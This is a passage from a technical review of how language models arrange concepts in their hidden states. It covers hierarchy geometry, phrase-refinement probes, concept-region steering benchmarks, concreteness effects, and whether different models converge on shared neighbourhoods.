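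Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

Simplices are even easier to get, because any five points in 2,048 dimensions form one unless a point lies exactly in the flat subspace through the others. Finding that five categories form a simplex is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about them.

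Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy are at right angles to those for sadness, and argue that opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker because, in Park and colleagues' account, joy and sadness would be two corners of one simplex, and corners needn't be opposite each other. In the animal example, BIRD and FISH have a cosine of 4/5 because both contain the ANIMAL part.

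Park and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply, but the slides from their 2025 conference talk include a comparison with shuffled vectors on the WordNet hierarchy. Whether such a comparison answers the objection depends on what the researcher shuffles, as a later study illustrates.

### A hierarchy from word counts

The criticism leaves open whether models learn hierarchies in some other form. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive one from how often words appear near each other. They measure this for words i and j by

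M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. M is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur close together more often than chance. In real text, M falls roughly exponentially, on average, with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree.

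Earlier work showed that word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector per word, in effect builds its vectors from the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the words, and multiplying it by M only scales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the total squared length of the word vectors.

A seven-word tree can show which patterns come first. ORGANISM has the children PLANT and ANIMAL, PLANT has FLOWER and TREE, and ANIMAL has BIRD and FISH. Suppose M is 1 for a word with itself and halves with each step along the tree, so it is 1/2 for BIRD and ANIMAL, 1/4 for BIRD and FISH, and 1/16 for BIRD and FLOWER. Multiplying a pattern by M replaces each word's value with the sum of all the words' values, each weighted by its M with that word.

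- **Birds against fish.** Give BIRD the value 1, FISH −1 and every other word 0. All the other words are equally far from BIRD and FISH, so the two contributions cancel and these words stay at 0. BIRD becomes 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and FISH becomes −0.75, so the eigenvalue is 0.75. FLOWER against TREE gives the same value.
- **Plants against animals.** Give the three plant words the value 1, the three animal words −1 and ORGANISM 0. PLANT becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 1.5. FLOWER becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/16, which is also 1.5. The animal words become −1.5, so the eigenvalue is 1.5.

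The broad division therefore has twice the eigenvalue of the narrow ones. Only one pattern has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.64. In that pattern, all the words have the same sign, and each word's value depends only on its level in the tree. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits appear in order from broad to narrow in any complete binary tree, as long as M is positive and falls with distance.

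They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For each tree, they compared the k leading directions of the real vectors with the k predicted ones. The overlap between the two sets is 1 if both span the same space and averages k/15 if the directions are unrelated. In word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output matrix, the overlap was well above its value after shuffling the vectors among the words.

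This comparison answers the objection about meaningless groups, because the shuffled version has the same tree and vectors and differs only in which word is paired with which vector. The conclusions were similar with and without whitening. The match also held for things people can't see, since trees under "cognition" did much better than their shuffled versions.

Nava and Wyart then measured Park and colleagues' right angles, both in Gemma's output matrix and in vectors built only from their formula for M. In both, the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the true parent and clearly not perpendicular to a randomly assigned parent. The formula's success suggests that co-occurrence alone can produce the angles. But the comparison with random parents can't show that the angles depend on meaning, because meaningless letters produce the same pattern. The table gives the cosine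 between the parent and the step from parent to child. Each parent is the mean of its group: (a, b, c) or (d, e, f) for the letters, and the three animal words or the three plant words for BIRD.

| | True parent | Wrong parent |
|---|---|---|
| The letter a, from six meaningless letters | 0 | −0.50 |
| BIRD, from the seven-word tree | −0.05 | −0.56 |

Only the true parent's mean includes the child, and this is enough to separate the two columns. The order of the splits is therefore better evidence of a learned hierarchy than the right angles are.

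Nava and Wyart conclude that a model needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies to produce this arrangement. That seems right about the arrangement's origin, although a model could still use it even if it arose for another reason. Their derivation covers word2vec, and nobody has extended it to the training of a full language model. They also left out ambiguous words and tested only one language model.

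Output vectors are the same in every context, and each covers a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead studies hidden states in the intermediate layers, and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart's summary of the paper, a linear map can predict the hidden states of a more general concept from those of a more specific one.

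### From "report" to "environmental audit report"

The refinement probe in *Meaning Contracts*, whose template problems came up earlier, follows phrases through five levels of growing specificity and measures their hidden states in context. It has 48 chains of phrases: 20 refinements, 20 controls and eight that test other kinds of change. These two start from the same noun:

| Level | Refinement | Control |
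|---|---|---|
| 1 | report | report |
| 2 | audit report | written report |
| 3 | environmental audit report | written dated report |
| 4 | annual environmental audit report | written dated formal report |
| 5 | certified annual environmental audit report | written dated formal official report |

A step counts as refinement if the longer phrase is still about the same kind of thing, normally implies the shorter one but not the reverse, and names a recognised subtype. The control chains add properties that are already typical, such as "written" and "dated" for reports. These properties also narrow the meaning a little, so the difference between refinement and control chains probably understates the effect of narrowing.

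People agreed with the distinction. Three native English speakers compared pairs of chains and chose the one that narrowed its starting term more, giving the intended answer in 179 of 180 cases. Three others had the harder task of judging single steps, and assigned 82% to the right kind of chain. By majority vote, they confirmed all 20 controls and 17 of the 20 refinements. The exceptions were the chains for "blanket", "camera" and "toy".

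The study placed each phrase in 16 sentences and averaged each sentence's hidden states over its tokens, giving one point per sentence. It used the centre of the 16 points to measure how far a phrase had moved from level 1, and their log-volume to measure how much space they occupied. The table compares level 5 with level 1, averaged over all layers. "Extra" means refinement minus control.

| Model | Extra distance, all chains | Extra distance, same seven nouns | Extra fall in log-volume, all chains | Extra fall in log-volume, same seven nouns |
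|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.56 | 6.85 | 2.28 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 2.02 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.83 | 14.12 | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.72 | 3.24 | 2.60 | 2.07 |

The refined phrases moved further and contracted more in all four models. The columns for seven nouns compare only chains that share a starting noun, such as "report", "invoice" or "licence", so differences between starting nouns don't explain the result. The distances can't be compared between models, because the typical vector length differs from model to model.

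The gap in log-volume is unlikely to be due to chance. At one middle layer per model, randomly reassigning the labels "refinement" and "control" to the chains rarely produced a gap as large as the real one (p ≤ 0.0024). The confidence intervals of the two kinds of chain were fully separate at 62–94% of layers, depending on the model. The evidence for the extra distance is stronger with Mahalanobis distance, where the intervals were separate at 98–100% of layers in every model. With Euclidean distance, they were separate at 93% of layers in Gemma but at only 21–33% in the other models.

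In the last fifth of Llama's layers, refined phrases at level 3, such as "environmental audit report", had on average moved further from their starting point than control phrases at level 5, such as "written dated formal official report". This result is for Mahalanobis distance with the last token as the readout.

One reason for caution about the contraction is sentence length. The study kept sentences nearly the same length across levels, so a longer phrase leaves less room for the words that differ among the 16 sentences. This affects both refinements and controls, but the control sentences are about one token longer. A five-token phrase at level 5 would make up 45% of an average refinement sentence in Pythia and 42% of a control sentence. The refinement sentences would then share slightly more of their text, which could account for part of their smaller volume. This can't easily explain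 the whole result, because refinements also contracted more than controls at 78–94% of layers when the readout was the last token, which involves no averaging.

The second reason comes from chains of near-synonyms, such as "large object", "large big object", and so on to "large big huge enormous object". Each added word makes the phrase more emphatic but hardly more specific. In Llama and Gemma, the clouds for these phrases shrank less than those for the refinements, as expected if narrowing the meaning causes the contraction. In Pythia and Qwen, they shrank about as much. The clouds for hedged phrases such as "somewhat partly fragile object" shrank the least in all four models. With only four chains of each kind, these comparisons can't settle whether clouds contract only when the meaning narrows.

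The probe also doesn't show that specific concepts lie inside general ones. The region for "environmental audit report" is smaller than the region for "report", but its centre is in a different place, so it could lie partly or wholly outside the larger region.

### Does a region fitted to some animals contain others?

MAXBENCH, the benchmark Appapogu and colleagues used to compare directions, flat sheets and other shapes, is more closely related to containment. A good region for ANIMALS should include animals that weren't used to find it. The benchmark tests this indirectly, through the text a model writes when its hidden states come from the region.

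For each animal, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in the animal's name. The team removed the name and recorded the hidden state from which the model being studied would predict it. For each concept with subcategories, they made ten versions of the data. Five left out an entire subcategory, such as a class of animals, and five left out individual members at random.

They fitted each shape to the remaining data and then drew points from it. For a flat sheet, a point is

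s = Lz + b

where b is the mean of the concept's hidden states, the columns of L are between one and 16 directions, and z holds random coordinates. While the model answered an unrelated request, they replaced its hidden state h with a mixture:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The strength α decreased as the answer went on. Each shape provided 30 points for each of five requests. A second language model rated, from 0 to 2, how well each answer expressed the concept, how fluent it was, and whether it still followed the request. A fourth score measured how evenly the answers covered different animals and animal classes. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one is low.

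The table gives results for Gemma 3 1B. The last two columns show how many of the animals and countries in the answers were missing from the fitting data.

| Shape | Overall score | Unseen animals | Unseen countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sheet from differences between class means | 1.59 | 72 | 36 |
| Flat sheet from factor analysis | 1.58 | 72 | 26 |
| Region from a model of general text | 1.40 | 61 | 65 |
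| One direction, from a difference of means | 1.04 | 41 | 11 |
| Several directions from a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 36 | 24 |
| One direction, learned by training | 0.68 | 6 | 4 |

The flat sheets did best overall, and three other ways of fitting them scored almost as well. The regions that Shafran and colleagues fit to general text produced the most unseen countries, but that text probably mentions nearly every country, so this isn't generalisation from a few examples.

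An answer can name an animal that was missing from the data even if the region doesn't contain that animal's hidden state. The model can already name many animals, so if a point near the centre of ANIMALS only makes it more likely to mention some animal, its later layers can supply an unseen one. In Gemma 3 1B, points scattered around the centre with no preferred directions scored 1.39. They did much worse in the other three models, so the directions evidently matter there.

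A more direct test would take the hidden states of the left-out animals and measure how far they lie from the fitted sheet:

distance = ‖(I − LLᵀ)(h − b)‖

If reptiles were missing from the data, this distance should be much smaller for reptiles than for tools. The test would also have to check that the reptiles lie near the other animals within the flat sheet, because the sheet extends forever.

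Days of the week have an order, which allows a different kind of test. One method computes the mean hidden state for each day and draws a smooth closed curve through these means. If some days are missing, the curve interpolates between the remaining ones.

| Model | Curve, all days | Curve, some days missing | Best flat sheet, some days missing | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
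| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.80 |

The curve did only slightly worse when days were missing, so it bridged the gap fairly well. But it never beat the best flat sheet given the same incomplete data. Its clearest advantage, in Gemma, depended on having all seven days.

### How context moves concrete and abstract words

Apart from the days, the benchmark's concepts consist of things people can see, plus the years. For perceptibility, the main evidence is from Hu and colleagues, who studied how a change of context moves a word's hidden state. They used about 1,000 words for which people had rated how concrete the meaning is. They placed each word in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: hammer.", and in five others. One of these mentions the word's sensory properties, for example, and another a typical situation. The displacement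 of word w in context τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's hidden state and τ₀ is the neutral sentence. Two properties of the displacement matter here. One is its length, relative to the length of the neutral vector. The other is its deviation, the angle between this word's displacement and the average direction in which all the words move in the same context. Suppose the average direction is (1, 0). If "hammer" moves by (2, 0.2), its deviation is about 6°. If "hope" moves by (1, 1), its deviation is 45°.

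The full study covers 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The displacements did not closely follow one direction in any model, and the strongest direction accounted for only 7–15% of their variance. They were still related, with a typical deviation between 38° and 50°, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. Each context therefore moves the whole vocabulary in a broadly similar direction, with large differences between words.

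Hu and colleagues measured how these differences relate to concreteness in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of each model's depth. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the four models.

| | Depth 25% | Depth 50% | Depth 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness and deviation | −0.41 to −0.22 | −0.32 to −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.21 |
| Concreteness and length | −0.13 to −0.07 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.22 |
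| Density and deviation | −0.23 to −0.11 | −0.22 to −0.15 | −0.16 to −0.10 |
| Density and length | −0.32 to −0.28 | −0.32 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.22 |

More concrete words deviated less from the average direction in every model and at every depth. The relationship is consistent but not strong, with concreteness accounting for only 4–17% of the variation in rank (the squared correlations). How far words moved showed no comparable pattern, since concrete words moved slightly less than abstract ones in the early layers and slightly more in the later ones.

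A word's density is the average cosine similarity between its word2vec vector and those of other words, so it is high for words with many close neighbours. Words in dense areas moved less at all depths. Hu and colleagues chose their words so that concreteness and density were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.018), so neither result is a side effect of the other. Concrete and abstract words could still differ in frequency or part of speech. A sentence about the sensory properties of a hammer is also more natural than one about the sensory properties of hope, and an odd sentence might displace a word unusually, whatever the word means.

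Hu and colleagues interpret the result as showing that abstract words are more flexible, moving in more varied directions across contexts. The measure doesn't quite support this, because it compares a word with other words in the same context rather than with itself in other contexts. "Hope" could move in the same unusual direction in all five sentences and still have a large deviation every time. Comparing each word's five displacements with each other would test flexibility.

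These results also don't show whether abstract words have looser neighbourhoods. A word can move a long way when its context changes and still keep the same neighbours, if they move with it. Hu and colleagues collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words spanning the whole range of concreteness, which would allow a direct test. One could measure the spread of each word's 100 hidden states, divide it by the distance from their centre to the nearest other word's centre, and see whether the ratio rises as concreteness falls. The study uses the passages to compare models instead.

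## Do different models form the same neighbourhoods?

Language models from different developers form similar neighbourhoods. For common English nouns, about half of a word's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the average of seven others, while chance would produce almost no overlap. The neighbourhoods in language models are much less similar to those in image models, and they match mainly on broad categories. Researchers still dispute whether models become more alike as they improve, partly because the result depends on the measure, the layers and the number of examples.

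### Why the coordinates don't match

One model may have 3,072 numbers in each hidden state and another 4,096, which rules out an entry-by-entry comparison. Even if the widths are equal, entry 17 in one model has no reason to correspond to entry 17 in the other. A model can also stretch its space without changing its predictions, as long as its output layer undoes the stretch:

| | Original model | First coordinate ten times as large |
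|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| "leash" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Output vector of some next token | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |

The inner products with the output vector are 0, 3 and 2 in both columns, so the two models make the same predictions. But the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" in the original model and "leash" in the stretched one.

How far real models differ in this way depends on how they are trained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs had matching neighbours, however much data they trained on. With weight decay, the neighbours matched reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. In image classifiers, neighbours matched more often than the theory predicted. With 250,000 training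 images, all 96 pairs had matching neighbours even without weight decay.

### Four ways to compare two spaces

All four methods run the same N words through both models. The rows of X and Y are the two models' centred vectors for these words.

Researchers can compare two models without aligning their coordinates by listing the distance or cosine similarity between every pair of words in each model, then correlating the two lists. This method, called representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. Rotating or enlarging either space doesn't change the result. A rank correlation is also unaffected by any distortion that keeps the pairs in the same order from nearest to farthest.

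Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. In its linear form it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two tables are the same up to scale, and it ignores shifts, rotations and enlargement. Directions with large variance dominate it, so two models can score high by agreeing on a few broad divisions.

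Alignment by rotation (the Procrustes method) finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖². The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A common score is the sum of the entries of Σ divided by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit. This score is unaffected by the same changes as CKA. The method's practical advantage is that it gives an error for each word, so a researcher can see which words don't fit.

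Neighbour overlap compares only who is near whom. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat", "wolf" and "horse" in one model and "cat", "wolf" and "leash" in another, the overlap for "dog" at k = 3 is 2/3. The score for the models is the average over all words:

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

Here Nₖᴬ(i) and Nₖᴮ(i) are the sets of word i's k nearest neighbours in the two models. If the two sets were unrelated, each neighbour in one would have a k/(N − 1) chance of being in the other. For k = 3, that chance is 0.0006 in a vocabulary of 5,000 words but 1/3 in a vocabulary of ten. Neighbour overlap is unaffected by any change that keeps the same nearest neighbours, including changes in how far away they are. It also doesn't capture that "leash" and "horse" are related to "dog" in different ways.

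The topological test from the section on fine-tuning ignores even more, since it doesn't use which point belongs to which word.

These measures can contradict each other. Suppose two models place six words on a line:

| | Two animals | Two tools | Two emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 30, 31 |
| Model B | 0, 1 | 30, 31 | 10, 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 1.0. But the tools and the emotions have swapped places, and the three global measures are low, with a distance-table correlation of 0.04, a CKA of 0.02 and a rotation score of 0.14. Conversely, if large categories stay in place while their members swap positions at random, the global measures may hardly change, but the overlap at small k falls sharply.

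### The claim that models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their hidden states converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For their main evidence, they ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models. They computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest value. Better language models had more overlap with the vision models.

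Comparing text with images is a demanding test, because a model trained only on pictures has never processed a sentence. The agreement was small, though. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B and the vision model DINOv2, and found an overlap of 0.135, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. An image and its caption therefore shared one or two of their ten nearest neighbours.

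### Scores that grow with the size of the model

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models can score higher for two reasons unrelated to convergence.

One reason is width. If we randomly re-pair the captions and images, CKA doesn't fall to zero. Its average is

√(PR_A × PR_B) / (N − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of each cloud of points. With 1,024 inputs and a participation ratio of 100 in both models, unrelated data score about 0.10, and with a ratio of 400 they score 0.39. Wider models usually have more room for a high ratio. The chance level of neighbour overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, in every case.

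The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Comparing each layer of a 32-layer model with each layer of a 24-layer one gives 768 scores, and the highest will be high partly by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with one procedure:

1. Shuffle which caption belongs to which image, in the same way for every layer.
2. Recompute the scores of all pairs of layers and take the highest.
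3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Convert the real score s into max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)), so that 0 means no better than the threshold and 1 is still a perfect match.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and how good the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for rotation alignment and stayed at about 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, but not on a shared global arrangement or even on the same local distances.

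### Does the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues accept the result for neighbour overlap but dispute the one for CKA. The threshold τ depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which needn't be the pair that matches best. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can reverse a trend:

| | Highest CKA | Threshold τ | Corrected score |
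|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (invented numbers) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Larger model (invented numbers) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

They tested this on four families of language models. The next table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over 17 of them.

| Family | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
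| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real score rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the trend had the same sign after correction in all four families.

This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't confirm the original claim. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three sizes fall into any particular order one time in six by chance. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, scaling every vector to length 1 without first clipping extreme values changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap, the more robust result, from 0.84 to −0.92.

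Another 2026 study, by You and colleagues, argued for global convergence using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points, and larger models share more of these links. But the tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of the shared ones. Most of this evidence is therefore neighbour overlap at k = 1.

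### Neighbours among a thousand and among millions

How local the k nearest neighbours are also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photo of a car are the nearest 1%, and may include lorries and motorbikes if there are few other cars. Among 15 million images, they may all show the same kind of car from the same angle. Koepke and colleagues kept the original images and captions but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. It stayed stable when they increased k with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Among a million items, better language models no longer had an advantage at k = 10, but they still had one at 1%.

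Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale, since a fixed k covers ever shorter distances. Their own measurements suggest that this is a real difference between the models and not a quirk of the score. They increased a collection of captioned images from 256 to 16,384 and estimated how fast the overlap falls at a fixed k:

| Pair of models | Fall in overlap each time the collection doubles |
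|---|---|
| Vision and language | 33% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| Two Pythia-410M models from different random starts | under 1% |
| Unrelated models | 50% |

Two copies of Pythia-410M match almost as well on fine distinctions as on broad ones, while a vision model and a language model match mostly on broad ones.

Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern with images from ImageNet and captions of up to 500 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models. Measured by the rank correlation of distance tables, which gives more weight to fine distinctions, it was only 51–58%. The rank correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of each space and 0.55 when they included all of them. The remaining directions aren't noise, because six language models ordered the captions within an image class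 almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. Some of that agreement may be due to shared wording, since almost any language model will represent captions that share words similarly.

Caption quality also matters. Koepke and colleagues reported that recent language models no longer match vision models better as they improve on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models on several sets of captions. The correlation between overlap with a vision model and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. Calibration did not change the second figure, and it fell to 0.59 when another model cut these captions to a tenth of their length, so cleanliness seems to matter more than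 length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with accuracy on school mathematics problems. All of these comparisons used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support only a trend in coarse agreement.

Herbst and colleagues also compared every layer of one model with every layer of another. On the Wikipedia captions, the best pair of layers from a vision model and a language model had an overlap of 0.143, while two language models reached about 0.5 across many early and middle layers. The final layers never gave the best match.

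### How far language models agree about words

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for single words, as opposed to whole texts such as captions. In *From Associations to Activations*, they studied 5,000 common English nouns in eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the cosine similarities from all layers of the other seven to form a consensus.

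The correlation between a model's own similarities and this consensus averaged 0.74. The model and the consensus also shared 51% of each noun's five nearest neighbours and 56% of its 200 nearest, compared with 0.1% and 4% expected by chance. An average of seven models is smoother than any one of them, so two individual models might agree less.

The correlation with the consensus depended heavily on how a noun's vector was read out. It was about 0.80 when the vector came from a fixed question or instruction, and 0.57 when the vector was an average over 50 sentences from the web, which bring in different topics and senses.

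Hu and colleagues also report shared relations between concepts across their 23 base models, after a shuffling correction like the one above. The agreement disappeared when they scrambled the context. Models with higher MMLU scores were more similar to Qwen2.5-32B, the best model in the study, in how context shifts their representations of words (r = 0.78). Size alone was a poor predictor of this similarity (r = 0.31). This is some evidence that better language models become more alike, but five of the 16 models in this comparison come from the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, and better models may have had more similar training data.

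### Hidden states and the associations a model produces

If a model's hidden states put "dog" near "wolf", does it also treat the two words as related when it answers questions? Schiekiera and colleagues tested this with two tasks from psychology, in more than 17.5 million trials:

- **Forced choice.** The model sees a noun and 16 candidates and picks the two most closely related. Over 313 trials, the noun meets every other noun in the vocabulary once.
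- **Free association.** The model sees a noun and writes five words that come to mind. Each noun gets 126 runs.

Each task gives a table of how often the model responded to noun i with word j. To stop common responses from dominating, the team replaced each count with

max(0, ln [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))])

The table's entry for a noun and a response is positive only if the model gives that response to the noun more often than the response's overall frequency would predict. Two nouns count as similar if their rows in the table have a high cosine similarity. "Dog" and "wolf" can therefore be similar even if the model never gives one in response to the other, as long as both lead to the same words.

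The table below compares these similarities with the hidden states, averaged over models, layers and readouts. FastText is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

| Compared with the model's hidden states | Correlation of similarity tables | Overlap, k = 5 | Overlap, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other seven models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
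| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The hidden states of seven other models predict a model's neighbourhoods much better than its own answers do. Of the two tasks used to collect those answers, forced choice is clearly the better predictor over the whole vocabulary, but free association is almost as good for the five nearest neighbours. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how completely each task fills its table of responses. Forced choice collects a judgement about every pair of nouns, while free associations are spread over thousands of different words, so two distantly related nouns rarely share a response. Compressing the free-association table, which merges similar responses, improved its correlation with the hidden states, as expected if this explanation is right.

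The best layer again depends on the readout. Forced choices matched the hidden states best about 30% of the way through the model with fixed prompts, and about 72% with the 50-sentence average. A study that measured only one of these depths could reach the wrong conclusion about where a model's associations come from. The match was closer for frequent nouns (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37). Forced choice had its largest advantage over free association for abstract nouns, such as words for thoughts and feelings. Its advantage was smaller for plants, animals and food, and the two tasks tied for nouns of quantity.

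The models have similar neighbourhoods but are still easy to tell apart. A classifier given only a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns identified which of the eight models had produced them in 99.96% of cases. With free associations, it was right in 58.7% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### A language model and a co-occurrence graph

Models might form similar neighbourhoods simply because they all reflect which words occur together in text. Bounias and Ploux compared CamemBERT with a network built only from word co-occurrences in the French public consultation they studied. Each point in the network is a group of words, such as "ice floe, melt". They mapped the network into a space, placing two groups close together if random walks along the links often visit both.

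The co-occurrence network and CamemBERT agreed on which groups were closest to a given group. For example, "Alps, glacier" was close to "ice floe, melt" in both. The agreement faded after the nearest ten to fifteen groups. The network links "snowfall, mountain" to the same theme, but in CamemBERT it was no more similar to "ice floe, melt" than other groups were. Across about 1,100 groups around "ice floe, melt", the correlation between distance in the network and cosine similarity in CamemBERT was −0.137. Full agreement would give a strongly negative correlation, since similarity should fall as distance grows. The overall structures also differ, in that some groups in the co-occurrence network connect different themes, while CamemBERT's network has hardly any such groups.

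Bounias and Ploux take this to mean that CamemBERT flattens the gradual transitions between topics, but their data allow other explanations. CamemBERT learned from 138 gigabytes of general French text, while the network learned only from the consultation, so the two may reflect different patterns of use. CamemBERT's vectors are also strongly anisotropic, so deflation might have revealed more of the larger structure. The figure of −0.137 comes from a single example.

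### What agreement can and can't show

Two language models usually share much of their training text and the task of predicting tokens, and their text describes the same world. Any of these could make their neighbourhoods similar, so a high overlap doesn't identify the cause. The two Pythia-410M models differ only in their random initial weights, so their stable agreement shows that these weights matter little, at least for that model.

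Agreement between language and vision models is better evidence of structure in the world than agreement among language models, because both the data and the training task differ. But this agreement is weaker and mostly limited to broad categories. Photographs are also not a neutral sample of the world, since people choose what to photograph much as they choose what to write about.

The training task can affect distances without affecting neighbours. Shi and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting in which two models learn from matched pairs with different contrastive losses. With enough data, both models rank all the distances in the same order, but the distances never match and CKA stays below 1. High neighbour overlap with low CKA could therefore mean that two models learned the same relations on different scales. But this doesn't explain the gap between real vision and language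 models, because a fit that allowed any such change of scale explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between their distances than a straight-line fit did.

Researchers could separate the causes by training models that differ in one respect at a time. Two models could learn from the same text with different objectives, from non-overlapping text with the same objective, or from the same facts in different languages. Comparing finished models from different companies can't separate the causes, because those models differ in all these respects and to an unknown degree.

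Disagreement between models' neighbourhoods is just as hard to interpret. The stretched model at the start of this section makes exactly the same predictions as the original, even though it has different neighbours.

Agreement between models also doesn't show what their hidden states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an animal's brain enters the same state when it sees a dog and when it sees a fox in the dark, the state could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it could correctly represent "dog or fox in the dark". The correlation between the brain state and what the animal sees fits both descriptions equally well. Finding the same state in a second animal doesn't settle which is right, because both animals may be making the same error. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations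 in a task.

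## Does a tighter neighbourhood mean knowledge the model can reuse?

In one controlled experiment, two models learned invented categories. Members of the same category moved closer together in the models' hidden states, and the models began to extend properties from one member to another. It is still unknown whether the closeness caused this. Tightness can also be a disadvantage, because models learn a new concept less well alongside similar ones.

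Knowledge is reusable if a model can apply it beyond the cases in which it learned it. There are at least three ways to test this, and each gives a different prediction if neighbourhoods carry the knowledge:

- Teach the model a new property of sparrows and check whether it also attributes the property to wrens. The property should spread most to the nearest words, and more strongly when the category is tighter.
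- Show the model a few members of a new category and ask it to recognise others. A few examples should be enough if the members lie close together relative to the distance from other categories.
- Teach the model something new and check what it still knows. Old knowledge should last as long as the old arrangement does. But an update that moves "wren" may also move "sparrow", so similar concepts should disturb each other most.

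### Passing a property to a neighbour

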